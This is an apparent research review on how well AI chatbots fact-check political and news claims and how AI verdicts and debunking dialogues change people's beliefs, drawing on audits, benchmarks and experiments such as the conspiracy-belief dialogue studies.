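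The wording of a prompt also affects how accurate chatbots appear. NewsGuard's regular audits present each false claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* justifies the last two on the ground that real users arrive with assumptions and agendas. Some do, but a request to write propaganda tests whether a chatbot will refuse to help, not whether it can tell a worried reader the truth. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on average in January 2026, a figure that combines the two abilities.

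Refusals can even reverse a trend in measured accuracy. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that the share of answers repeating a falsehood almost doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the same year, chatbots stopped declining to answer. The last three rows of the table are derived from the first two.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
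|---|---|---|
| Repeated the falsehood | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the falsehood | 51% | 65% |
| Failures, if refusals count as failures | 49% | 35% |
| Falsehoods as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

Chatbots improved on the measure in the fourth row and got worse on the one in the fifth. Both results are correct, and which matters more depends on what the user would have done without a chatbot. If the user would have gone to a newspaper, a refusal does little harm but a confident error does much more, so the older chatbots may have been safer. A user who would have believed the rumour is better off with the newer ones. The same difficulty in judging refusals arose in the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, because Google's Gemini often declined to answer during the 2024 British election.

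Web search helps explain that change. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), companies had connected their chatbots to the web and made them answer more questions, which improved some answers but led to more falsehoods in others. An audit mostly tests what the model learned in training unless search is on, in which case it also tests what is on the web that day.

Testers who use a company's developer interface may get different answers from people who use its app. OpenAI made this objection to Full Fact, and Anthropic made a similar one about the voting test. The objection would be stronger if companies published their own results from the app. Audits also become outdated because companies respond to them. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Repeating those queries would therefore make Bing look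 better without showing whether it handles new falsehoods any better.

### Breaking news

Chatbots are least reliable when a story is a few hours old, which is when people most want an answer. NewsGuard (2025) recorded a 40% failure rate in June 2025, counting refusals, and attributed this to the order in which information appears. A false story can spread across hundreds of posts and websites before any reporter has checked it. A chatbot that searches in those hours finds many pages repeating the story and few or none contradicting it.

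Images make this harder. Dawn reported that during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok identified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. The opposite error occurred with Newsom's photographs of sleeping soldiers, which were new but were mistaken for old ones. Nobody had yet published a fact-check in either case, so a model could not have relied on one.

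Benchmarks built from archives miss this problem almost completely. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of the claims they tested were already old, and that models might do worse on emerging ones. Old pages can also lead to wrong answers. Popular Information reports that Copilot told a user worried about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006.

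### Thin or conflicting evidence

Some claims remain hard to check even when they are no longer new, because few reliable sources ever cover them. In NPR's audit, Claude's sources included sites aligned with the governments in question more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools are wrong more often where there are many doubtful sources and few reliable ones. An obscure local rumour may therefore be harder for a chatbot to check than a well-known conspiracy theory that many fact-checkers have covered.

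Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested what models do with poor evidence by controlling the evidence given to the models. They used the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections, taken from official voting guides in which parties explain their stance on each issue. In May and June 2026 they asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash what a party thought about an issue, and supplied a passage that set out the party's view. They then removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one, buried it among irrelevant ones or replaced it with the view of an opposing party.

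Three smaller models graded every answer on whether it represented the evidence accurately, avoided praising or criticising the party, and sounded only as certain as the evidence allowed. With clear evidence, the average score for the German parties was 97%. Adding irrelevant passages or swapping positions changed the score by at most one percentage point. The score fell to 86% when the passage was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when passages contradicted each other. The Dutch scores were higher but fell in the same order.

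When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position, while Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing and then often answered from memory. Peters and colleagues penalize this, though 93% of Claude's answers from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. Many users would probably rather have a likely answer with a warning than no answer. The models' answers about vague and contradictory passages are more worrying, because they often came without a warning. Models read a definite position into vague text, and in the German test GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the position in whichever of two conflicting passages came first.

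Differences between parties were small when the evidence was clear, but some grew when it was not. When the passage was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a German left-wing party, than on the others, largely because it relied on memory more often. AI graders assigned these scores with no human check, and a small unsupported detail lowers a score as much as an invented argument does. Polistemics tests whether a chatbot correctly reports what a party wants, which is easier than deciding whether the party's claims are true.

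DeVerna and colleagues found a similar weakness in older models. When the search for summaries missed the relevant article, the models should have answered "not enough information", but they often gave a verdict anyway. Users can't tell these verdicts from well-supported ones because both are stated in the same confident tone.

### Claims that are true in part

Politicians often make accurate but misleading claims, which need finer ratings than true or false. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Hoes and colleagues in which GPT-3 matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts after the researchers reduced them to true or false. On the full six-point scale, GPT-3 correctly identified 47% of the Mostly True claims and 10% of the True ones.

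Even the 70% is less impressive than it sounds. In DeVerna and colleagues' sample, 60% of claims fall in the lower half of PolitiFact's scale, so on a similar mix a program that always answered "false" would be right 60% of the time, despite getting every true claim wrong. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model they tested, came close to doing this. Unaided, it recognised almost none of the 639 claims that PolitiFact had rated True, and it rated a large share of all claims Mostly False.

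### Citations that do not support the answer

A link helps a user check a chatbot's claim only if the linked page supports it, and it often doesn't. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources failed to support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were made up. The rest lacked a proper citation, so many may have been true.

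Earlier results were worse. The German broadcaster DW reported on a BBC test from early 2025 in which ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions using BBC articles. Of the quotations they attributed to those articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in them. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a follow-up study by the European Broadcasting Union with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, found major accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers. That study covered news in general, so its figure is not an error rate for political claims.

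In DeVerna and colleagues' study, GPT-4o mini mislabeled almost four in ten claims even when it cited generally credible sources. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99% of the rated sources in the study counted as generally credible, though they leaned left overall.

### Are PolitiFact's labels the truth?

All of these scores depend on the graders being right. PolitiFact's labels are judgements by journalists, and a critic could say that a chatbot's answer can differ from them without being wrong.

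The critic is right about some labels. PolitiFact gave False to a Facebook claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland, and Pants on Fire to one that a video showed Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". Both claims are false, but Pants on Fire means that a claim is also ridiculous, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which of these two is more ridiculous. PolitiFact also gave Mostly False to Mike Pence's statement that American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. That verdict depends on which features of the laws one compares, and careful people could disagree by a step or two on the rating scale.

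The scoring makes such differences look more serious than they are. GPT-4o with search and curated evidence matched 98% of PolitiFact's False verdicts but only 64% of its Pants on Fire ones, and it seems to have labelled most of the remaining Pants on Fire claims False. Either label would have told a user that the claim was false, yet macro F1 penalises this mistake as heavily as calling the same claim True. Two models that each match 30% of the labels could therefore get similar scores even if one is never more than a step away on the rest and the other regularly confuses True with False, though only the first would be useful as a fact-checker.

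The objection is much weaker at the two ends of the scale. If PolitiFact rates a claim False and a model rates it True, one of them has probably got the facts wrong, and a reader can often find out which from the sources PolitiFact lists. Frequent disagreements of that size would be good evidence against a chatbot, whatever one thinks of PolitiFact. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it is very weak evidence of accuracy if the model copied PolitiFact's verdict instead of reaching it from other evidence. If PolitiFact were biased in its choice of claims or its verdicts, a model that copied it would inherit the bias and still get an excellent score. The same caution applies to comparisons of Grok's public replies with the verdicts of hired fact-checkers, although those verdicts aren't already online for Grok to find.

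Other standards of truth can be more contentious than PolitiFact's. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, reported that four chatbots gave 74 false answers out of 400 to questions it wrote to elicit falsehoods popular with the left or the right. One question was about child hunger. The site's correct answer was that on an average day, a child goes hungry because of poverty in 0.19% of American households with children. A chatbot that reported food insecurity, a broader measure that covers a whole year, would give a far higher figure. Whether that answer is false or addresses a slightly different question depends on the exact wording and on how strict the grader is. The audit also found 86 citations of nonexistent sources, which are errors under any political standard.

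Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describes a benchmark from the Estonian Language Institute that measures factual accuracy even less directly. It scores models on whether they avoid taking positions on topics that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. A government may have good reasons to want these scores, but a model could score well and still judge poorly whether a particular claim is true.

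A better benchmark could keep PolitiFact's claims but give the model only documents published before PolitiFact's article, so that it had no verdict to copy. Researchers would score each answer by its distance from PolitiFact's label and have several fact-checkers rate the same claims independently. If the fact-checkers chose the same label only 80% of the time, researchers should not expect a model that reached its own verdicts to match PolitiFact's label more than about 80% of the time.

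## Experiments that show people an AI verdict on a headline or post

An accurate verdict helps only if it makes readers' beliefs more accurate. Researchers test this by comparing people who see headlines or posts with a verdict attached with people who see them without one. The best-known of these experiments found that ChatGPT's verdicts brought no overall benefit. It used a 2023 model that was far worse at fact-checking than current ones, but it shows how a checker can catch nearly every falsehood and still leave its readers no better informed.

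### The ChatGPT headline experiment

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half false, and half favoured each party. The researchers asked one group whether each headline was accurate and a separate group whether they would share it, because thinking about accuracy can change what people are willing to share.

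Within each group, some people saw only the headlines. Others also saw ChatGPT's answer below each headline, or a button that revealed it. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search, whether each headline was likely to be true, and sorted its replies into "true", "false" and "unsure". Another set of participants saw fact-checks written by people.

ChatGPT correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines (90%) as false and was unsure about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled only three as true and four as false, and was unsure about the other 13. When unsure, it typically said that the event was possible but that it had no information about it. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so many of the events may have been missing from its training data.

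People who saw every ChatGPT answer scored 4.5 points lower on discernment, measured here in percentages of headlines believed, than those who saw none (95% confidence interval from 10.0 points lower to 0.9 points higher). That makes a benefit of more than about one point unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the answers did harm overall. In the sharing group, discernment fell by only 0.4 points. The human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing.

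The human and AI fact-checks differed in more than their source. Each human fact-check opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. DeVerna and colleagues added these checks at the request of reviewers and collected the responses between March and June 2024, a year after those of the control group. The researchers told participants only that they would see fact-checking information, not that people had written it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that definite, accurate fact-checks work, but little evidence about whether readers prefer a human source.

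### Why 90% accuracy on false headlines didn't help

The table shows how people responded to each kind of ChatGPT answer, compared with people who saw only the headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's answer | Number | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | not significant | +11.1 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | not significant | not significant |
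| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points | not significant |
| False | False | 18 | not significant | not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points | +9.8 points |

Surprisingly, belief in the 18 headlines that ChatGPT correctly flagged as false did not fall significantly (fourth row). The human fact-checks also did little to reduce belief in false headlines. Of their 18.1-point gain in discernment, 15.6 points came from greater belief in true headlines and only about 2.4 from less belief in false ones. Most of the possible improvement was in convincing people that true headlines were true, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those.

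The AI's wrong and uncertain verdicts account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points by which discernment fell. It called four true headlines false, a fifth of all the true ones, and belief in those four fell by 12.8 points, which lowers average belief in true headlines by about 2.6 points. It gave uncertain verdicts on two false headlines, a tenth of the false ones, and belief in those rose by 9.1 points, which raises average belief in false headlines by about 0.9 points.

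People became more willing to share the three true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, which raised discernment by about 1.7 points. They also became more willing to share the two false ones on which its verdict was uncertain, which lowered discernment by about one point. Small, statistically insignificant changes on the other headlines more than offset the remaining gain.

These figures depend on very few headlines, and a different pair of unsure answers might have produced a different result. DeVerna and colleagues note that in earlier research, people treated uncertain fact-checks as a sign that the claim was false, the opposite of what happened here.

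The unsure answers were also informative, because 13 of the 15 headlines that received one were true. A reader who believed every headline except those ChatGPT called false would have judged 34 of the 40 headlines (85%) correctly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the belief data and counted every unsure answer as an error, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at only 52%. Participants couldn't have discovered the pattern, because they weren't told which headlines were true until the end. An answer such as "I find no sign that this is false, and I usually recognise false stories" would have been much more useful to them, provided it was also true of new stories.

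Even correct advice often fails to change people's minds. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets on people taking AI advice, in tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to judging headlines. When people were wrong and the AI disagreed, they switched to the correct answer in only 34% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Mostly keeping their first judgement protected them from bad advice, but it also meant they rejected much of the good advice. Few of these tasks were political, so party loyalty can't be the only reason people ignore a correct verdict.

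### When people choose whether to look

People on X choose whether to ask Grok, so the version of DeVerna and colleagues' experiment in which participants clicked a button to see ChatGPT's answer is closer to how Grok is used. Its results look alarming at first. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left the answer closed. They were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines of every kind.

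The answers almost certainly did not cause a backfire effect as large as these differences suggest. When other participants were shown the same answers without a choice, their belief in the correctly labelled false headlines did not change significantly. Discernment was also almost identical between everyone who had the button and people who saw no answers. The gap therefore mostly reflects who opens a fact-check and on which headlines. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that people may have already made up their minds and looked for confirmation or to see whether the AI was wrong.

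About half of the participants opened most of ChatGPT's answers, 37 of the 40 on average, while the others opened only seven or eight. Among those who opened an answer, people with a favourable attitude to AI were more likely to share the headline whatever ChatGPT had said about it. Some users may press a fact-check button and share the post regardless of the verdict. That is a poor sign for fact-checks that people have to request, although a yes-or-no survey about 40 unrelated headlines doesn't show how people behave when they are puzzled by one claim and want to know the answer.

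### Tainted truth and implied truth

Psychologists studying eyewitness memory first described the tainted truth effect, in which an incorrect warning lowers belief in something true. When they warned people that a written account of an event contained errors, people also rejected accurate details. The 12.8-point fall in belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false is a clear example of this effect. He and colleagues found that wrong verdicts from a newer model, a GPT-5.1 chatbot, also shifted trust.

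If a platform labels some false posts, people may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong, and so believe unlabelled falsehoods more. This is called the implied truth effect. The assumption can be reasonable. Suppose half of all posts are false, and a platform labels 30% of the false ones and none of the true ones. Out of 100 posts, 50 true and 35 false ones carry no label, so an unlabelled post has a 59% chance of being true, up from 50%. A reader who raises their belief accordingly will be better calibrated on average, but will also believe those 35 falsehoods more.

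ChatGPT's unsure answers may have worked in a similar way, with readers taking its failure to call a headline false as mild support for the headline. This explanation is uncertain because every headline in that part of the experiment came with some kind of answer.

Automatic checking reduces the implied truth problem because a program can check nearly everything, but checking more posts also creates more chances to mislabel true ones. DeVerna and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false headlines, but they note that trustworthy content is far more common than misinformation. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts are true. A checker with ChatGPT's error rates would correctly label 90 of the 100 false posts, but it would also call 180 true posts false, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. To reduce that share to a tenth while still catching 90 false posts, it could mislabel only 10 of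 the 900 true posts, or about 1%.

### Human and AI labels on fact-checks

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but people might still dismiss a good fact-check because a machine produced it. Experiments that vary the stated source of a fact-check test this more directly than DeVerna and colleagues could.

Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people. They presented fact-checks of politicians as either the work of humans or AI-assisted. The AI had supposedly either written the whole check or retrieved one written by people. Reading the checks improved discernment even when people knew about the AI's role, including among those who had not viewed AI favourably beforehand. In some cases, Republicans who knew that AI was involved thought the fact-check less politically biased. Neither kind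 of check changed how people felt about the politicians or how competent they thought them, so the corrections seem to have affected factual beliefs without changing support for the politicians.

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) compared warnings from four sources in a May 2023 experiment with 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter. Each person saw eight posts, four of them false. Except in the control group, the false posts carried a warning from fact-checkers, other users, the platform or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the false posts. The AI warning had the largest effect (0.43 standard deviations) and the platform's had the smallest (0.27), but no difference between sources was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

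The AI warning had a clear advantage among people who distrusted news organisations, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' warning. He and colleagues cite this result. Among people who trusted news organisations, the AI warning had no advantage. The other warnings weakened as trust in the media fell, while the AI warning worked about equally well for everyone, so a low opinion of the other sources is enough to explain the difference.

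Two studies found less partisan bias in how people responded to fact-checks from AI. According to the Institute for Public Relations, Chung and colleagues showed 645 Americans a post with misinformation about one of the political parties, followed by a correction from human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with AI. Participants' party affected their judgement of the correction less when it came from AI or the crowd, although they trusted the human experts most overall. The University of Florida reports that, on politicised science topics, Moon and Kahlor found less partisan bias towards fact-checks attributed to AI than towards those attributed to scientists.

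### Progressives or Republicans?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about who responds to AI fact-checks. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (April 2026) reports on two experiments by Shan, Wattal and Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. Participants saw posts about topics such as climate change, vaccines, immigration and taxes. The researchers varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether the post came from a source with a high or low reputation. Participants then rated how believable the post was and said whether they would discuss or share it.

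AI fact-checks lowered belief in false news more than human fact-checks, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and put more weight on the source's reputation. *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking* (Shan, 2024), a dissertation that appears to describe the same experiments, reports that the AI's advantage among progressives extended to engagement with the posts and was larger when the poster had a good reputation. Thatcher's explanation is that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology.

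In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann found an advantage for AI labels among Republicans, despite having predicted that they would do worst. In September 2025, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a feed of 17 posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them misleading. Each misleading post was equally likely to carry no label, a label from fact-checkers, one from other users or one from AI. Hegemann recorded whether people liked, shared or commented on each misleading post.

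| Label on a misleading post | Change in engagement, excluding people who engaged with nothing | Change in engagement, everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −1.0 points (not significant) | −1.5 points |
| Other users | −2.1 points | −2.7 points |
| AI | −2.3 points | −2.8 points |

In the main analysis, which excludes the 241 people who never engaged with any post, people engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled misleading posts. The AI label therefore prevented about one engagement in 25. Its advantage over the fact-checkers' label was statistically significant but very small, at 1.3 points. Hegemann concludes that fact-checkers' labels don't influence what Republicans do, but the last column contradicts this, because those labels had a significant effect when the analysis included the people who never engaged.

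The labels improved discernment, measured as how much more often people engaged with true posts than with false ones. The gap was 1.5 points without a label and 4.4 points with one. Part of that gain could be an implied truth effect. Everyone saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts, so the labels may have made the unlabelled false posts look more acceptable. A separate group who saw no labels would have shown whether this happened.

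The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hegemann found that AI labels did slightly better than fact-checkers' labels among Republicans, but recruited no Democrats, so the study can't show whether Republicans respond to AI more than Democrats do. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher found no such difference between labels among conservatives, but they would probably have missed one that small, because they had only about 90 conservatives in each country if their participants divided evenly.

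Their finding about progressives is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Horne's sample included about 1,100 liberals, and among them the AI warning did no better than warnings from other sources. Political leaning did not significantly change the effect of any of the four warnings. Because Horne had much more data, the advantage among progressives may be a chance result or may depend on the particular posts in their study.

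The results may conflict partly because the studies used different posts. All the falsehoods in Hegemann's feed favoured the participants' own side, and Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. A Republican who holds that view has reason to discount a fact-checker's objection to something Trump said, and less reason to discount an AI's. Horne's posts could be on any topic, and many were not political, so suspicion of fact-checkers would have mattered less.

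Results can also depend on whether a study measures people's beliefs or their actions, which are only loosely related. In Horne's experiment, the correlation between trusting a false post and being willing to share it was only about 0.3. Hegemann's measure counts a comment as engagement even if the commenter is pointing out that the post is wrong. But differences in measurement can't explain the whole disagreement, since Shan reports the AI's advantage among progressives for both belief and engagement.

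How people understand "AI" may matter more. Hegemann contrasts the 2025 results with a 2020 study by Yaqub and colleagues, in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false stories. Shan, Wattal and Thatcher also used news from 2020 and 2022. In 2020 few people had used a chatbot, and an "AI" fact-checker would have been an unfamiliar program that sorted posts. By September 2025, Hegemann's participants could have used ChatGPT for nearly three years and asked Grok about posts on X, so an "AI" label probably meant something very different to them.

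In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 Americans that either a human or an AI had flagged a story. They also varied whether the checker relied on evidence, relied on typical features of fake news, or did not explain its method. People's trust depended on how strongly the interface triggered the machine heuristic. The wording and layout of an experiment could therefore unintentionally strengthen or weaken the effect of an "AI" label.

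Whether liberals or conservatives seem more responsive to ChatGPT's verdicts may depend on the comparison. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) had 1,000 people rate 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy, and others saw political-bias ratings from GroundNews, a service that compares news coverage. Liberals reacted most strongly when ChatGPT called a headline inaccurate, but ChatGPT's advantage over GroundNews was greatest among conservatives, because they gave GroundNews little weight. GroundNews rated bias rather than accuracy, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with human fact-checkers. Hoq and colleagues sorted the headlines by political leaning rather than accuracy, so the results show how far ChatGPT moved people but not whether it moved them towards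 the truth.

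## Experiments in which a chatbot argues with a person's own false belief

A verdict under a headline gives people little reason to abandon something they already believe. Dialogue experiments test whether a chatbot can do better by arguing against a person's own reasons for a belief. Most of these beliefs are conspiracy theories, which psychologists have often described as nearly immune to evidence because believers supposedly need them to be true.

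### The procedure

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they used the same arguments on everyone. One person may think the Moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave, and another because the photographs show no stars. An article about the flag won't persuade the second person. Committed believers also often know more of the details than anyone who argues with them. A language model can draw on information about nearly all of those details, so it can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

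The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo and followed these steps:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they believe and the evidence or experiences that convinced them.
2. The model condenses the description into a short statement.
3. The participant rates that statement from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis leaves out anyone who answers below 50.
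4. The participant has a three-round conversation with the model, lasting about eight minutes on average. A random 60% discuss their theory. For them, the model receives their reasons and their rating, along with an instruction to persuade them that the theory is unsupported. The other 40%, the control group, discuss an unrelated topic.
5. The participant rates the same statement again.

The experiment needs a control group because it selects people who gave high ratings, and high ratings tend to fall when people answer a second time. Comparing the two groups corrects for this. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to an AI.

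### How far belief fell, and for how long

In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory with the chatbot than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Each is a drop of about a fifth from people's initial belief. Belief in political theories also fell, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and 11.8 points for those about COVID-19. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, and much less certain among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

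Most participants still believed their theory, but less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the original belief. This is unusual, since the effects of corrections often fade. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their first rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

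The conversations also lowered belief in 15 other common conspiracy theories by about three points on average, although the model had not argued against them. This is a good result if those theories are false, but it could also reflect a general rise in scepticism, which would not improve people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. However, many of these theories are old and famous, so the model had plenty of published rebuttals to learn from.

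In June 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had told the journal about two errors: their analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They posted corrected data in September 2026 in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The detailed figures here are the original ones, and the corrected figures may differ slightly.

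The finding has also been reproduced with other data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Most of the other replications share authors with the original. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended it to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it on very recent events, such as the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the chatbot could counter such theories before they became entrenched. This is encouraging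 because chatbots tend to be least reliable on fresh news, though a model has much more information to draw on after a few days of reporting than in the first hours.

The most directly political replication is by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Before the 2024 election, they recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Partisan motivated reasoning should have been strong because the beliefs fit the participants' party, yet confidence fell most among those who were most convinced at the start, who also had the most room to move. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better or worse than tailoring them to the information behind the claim.

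### Which part of the conversation does the work

A conversation of this kind is longer, friendlier and more personal than a fact-check, contains more evidence, and comes from a machine. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026), changed these features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Study 1 used GPT-4 and Study 2 used GPT-5.2.

| Version | Study | Average fall in belief (points) |
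|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Rated statement omits the person's evidence | 1 | 13.3 |
| Person rates the belief before listing evidence | 1 | 10.3 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
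| One tailored message, no conversation | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 2 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference in Study 1. The model still told people that their theory was false, but it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies, stories and emotional appeals instead, such as asking a person who doubted the official account of 11 September to think of the victims. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds had no detectable effect either.

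The comparison with facts removed doesn't fully isolate the effect of facts, because the same instruction replaced evidence, sources and reasoning with emotional appeals, which some people may have found irritating. But the length of the replies doesn't seem to explain the effect. When the model wrote half as much, it kept most of its evidence and dropped most of the friendly remarks, and belief fell at least as far.

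The other comparisons are less conclusive than they appear in the table. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect. If presenting the exchange as a debate had reduced the effect by three points, the experiment would probably have missed it. The results give some confidence that none of these changes removed more than half the effect, but they don't show that the changes made no difference.

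These results fit the idea that people rely less on cues about the source when they have reasons to consider. They are hard to reconcile with the theory that people simply dismiss unwelcome evidence, but this is only a limited test of that theory because many conspiracy theories aren't associated with either party. Someone who stops believing in aliens at Area 51, for example, concedes nothing to the other party. In Study 2, the effect was 4.5 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, but the confidence interval ran from 10.2 points smaller to 1.2 points larger, so it is unclear whether the difference is real.

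### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

If people changed their minds because they saw the chatbot as an impartial machine, the effect should depend on how much they trusted AI. Costello and colleagues tested this by combining Study 2 with the two 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before the conversation. Belief fell by a further 2.1 points for each extra point of trust. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

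Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think is making the AI's arguments. Of the 955 participants, some knew they were talking to an AI, and others thought they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by a similar amount in both groups. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, notes that the result also held for other questionable beliefs.

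In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief and had them talk to ChatGPT-4o for up to five rounds. Depending on the label they were given, participants thought they were talking to ChatGPT, to an expert on the topic, or to another survey respondent who disagreed with them. Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief. The expert label produced a significantly larger effect than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not.

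Goel and colleagues conclude that human experts have a much stronger appeal than AI. That goes somewhat beyond the comparison, because an expert can be clearly more persuasive than a layperson, and ChatGPT can fail to be, without a significant difference between the expert and ChatGPT. The result is therefore compatible with Boissin and colleagues' finding, and both suggest that being an AI neither helps nor hurts much and that the arguments matter more than whether the source is labeled as an AI.

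*Just the Facts* suggests that a well-informed human could perhaps do the same job as a chatbot if they could supply comparable evidence, but few people could do that for whatever theory a stranger names. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is more persuasive than even experts when both argue in writing.

This evidence does not establish what happens when a user thinks the chatbot favours the other party. Goel and colleagues asked participants how objective they considered AI, and found that the answer did not predict how much ChatGPT changed their beliefs. But they only measured this opinion and did not assign it at random. People who consider AI objective may differ from others in education, chatbot use or how firmly they hold the false belief, and any of these differences could hide an effect of perceived neutrality. The analysis of trust has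 the same problem. Someone can also distrust AI in general, perhaps because it makes mistakes, without suspecting it of favouring Democrats. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to randomly vary what people think of the chatbot's politics.

### A conversation or an article?

In *Just the Facts*, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This matters because a single message costs less than a conversation, and because most people on X get one reply and leave.

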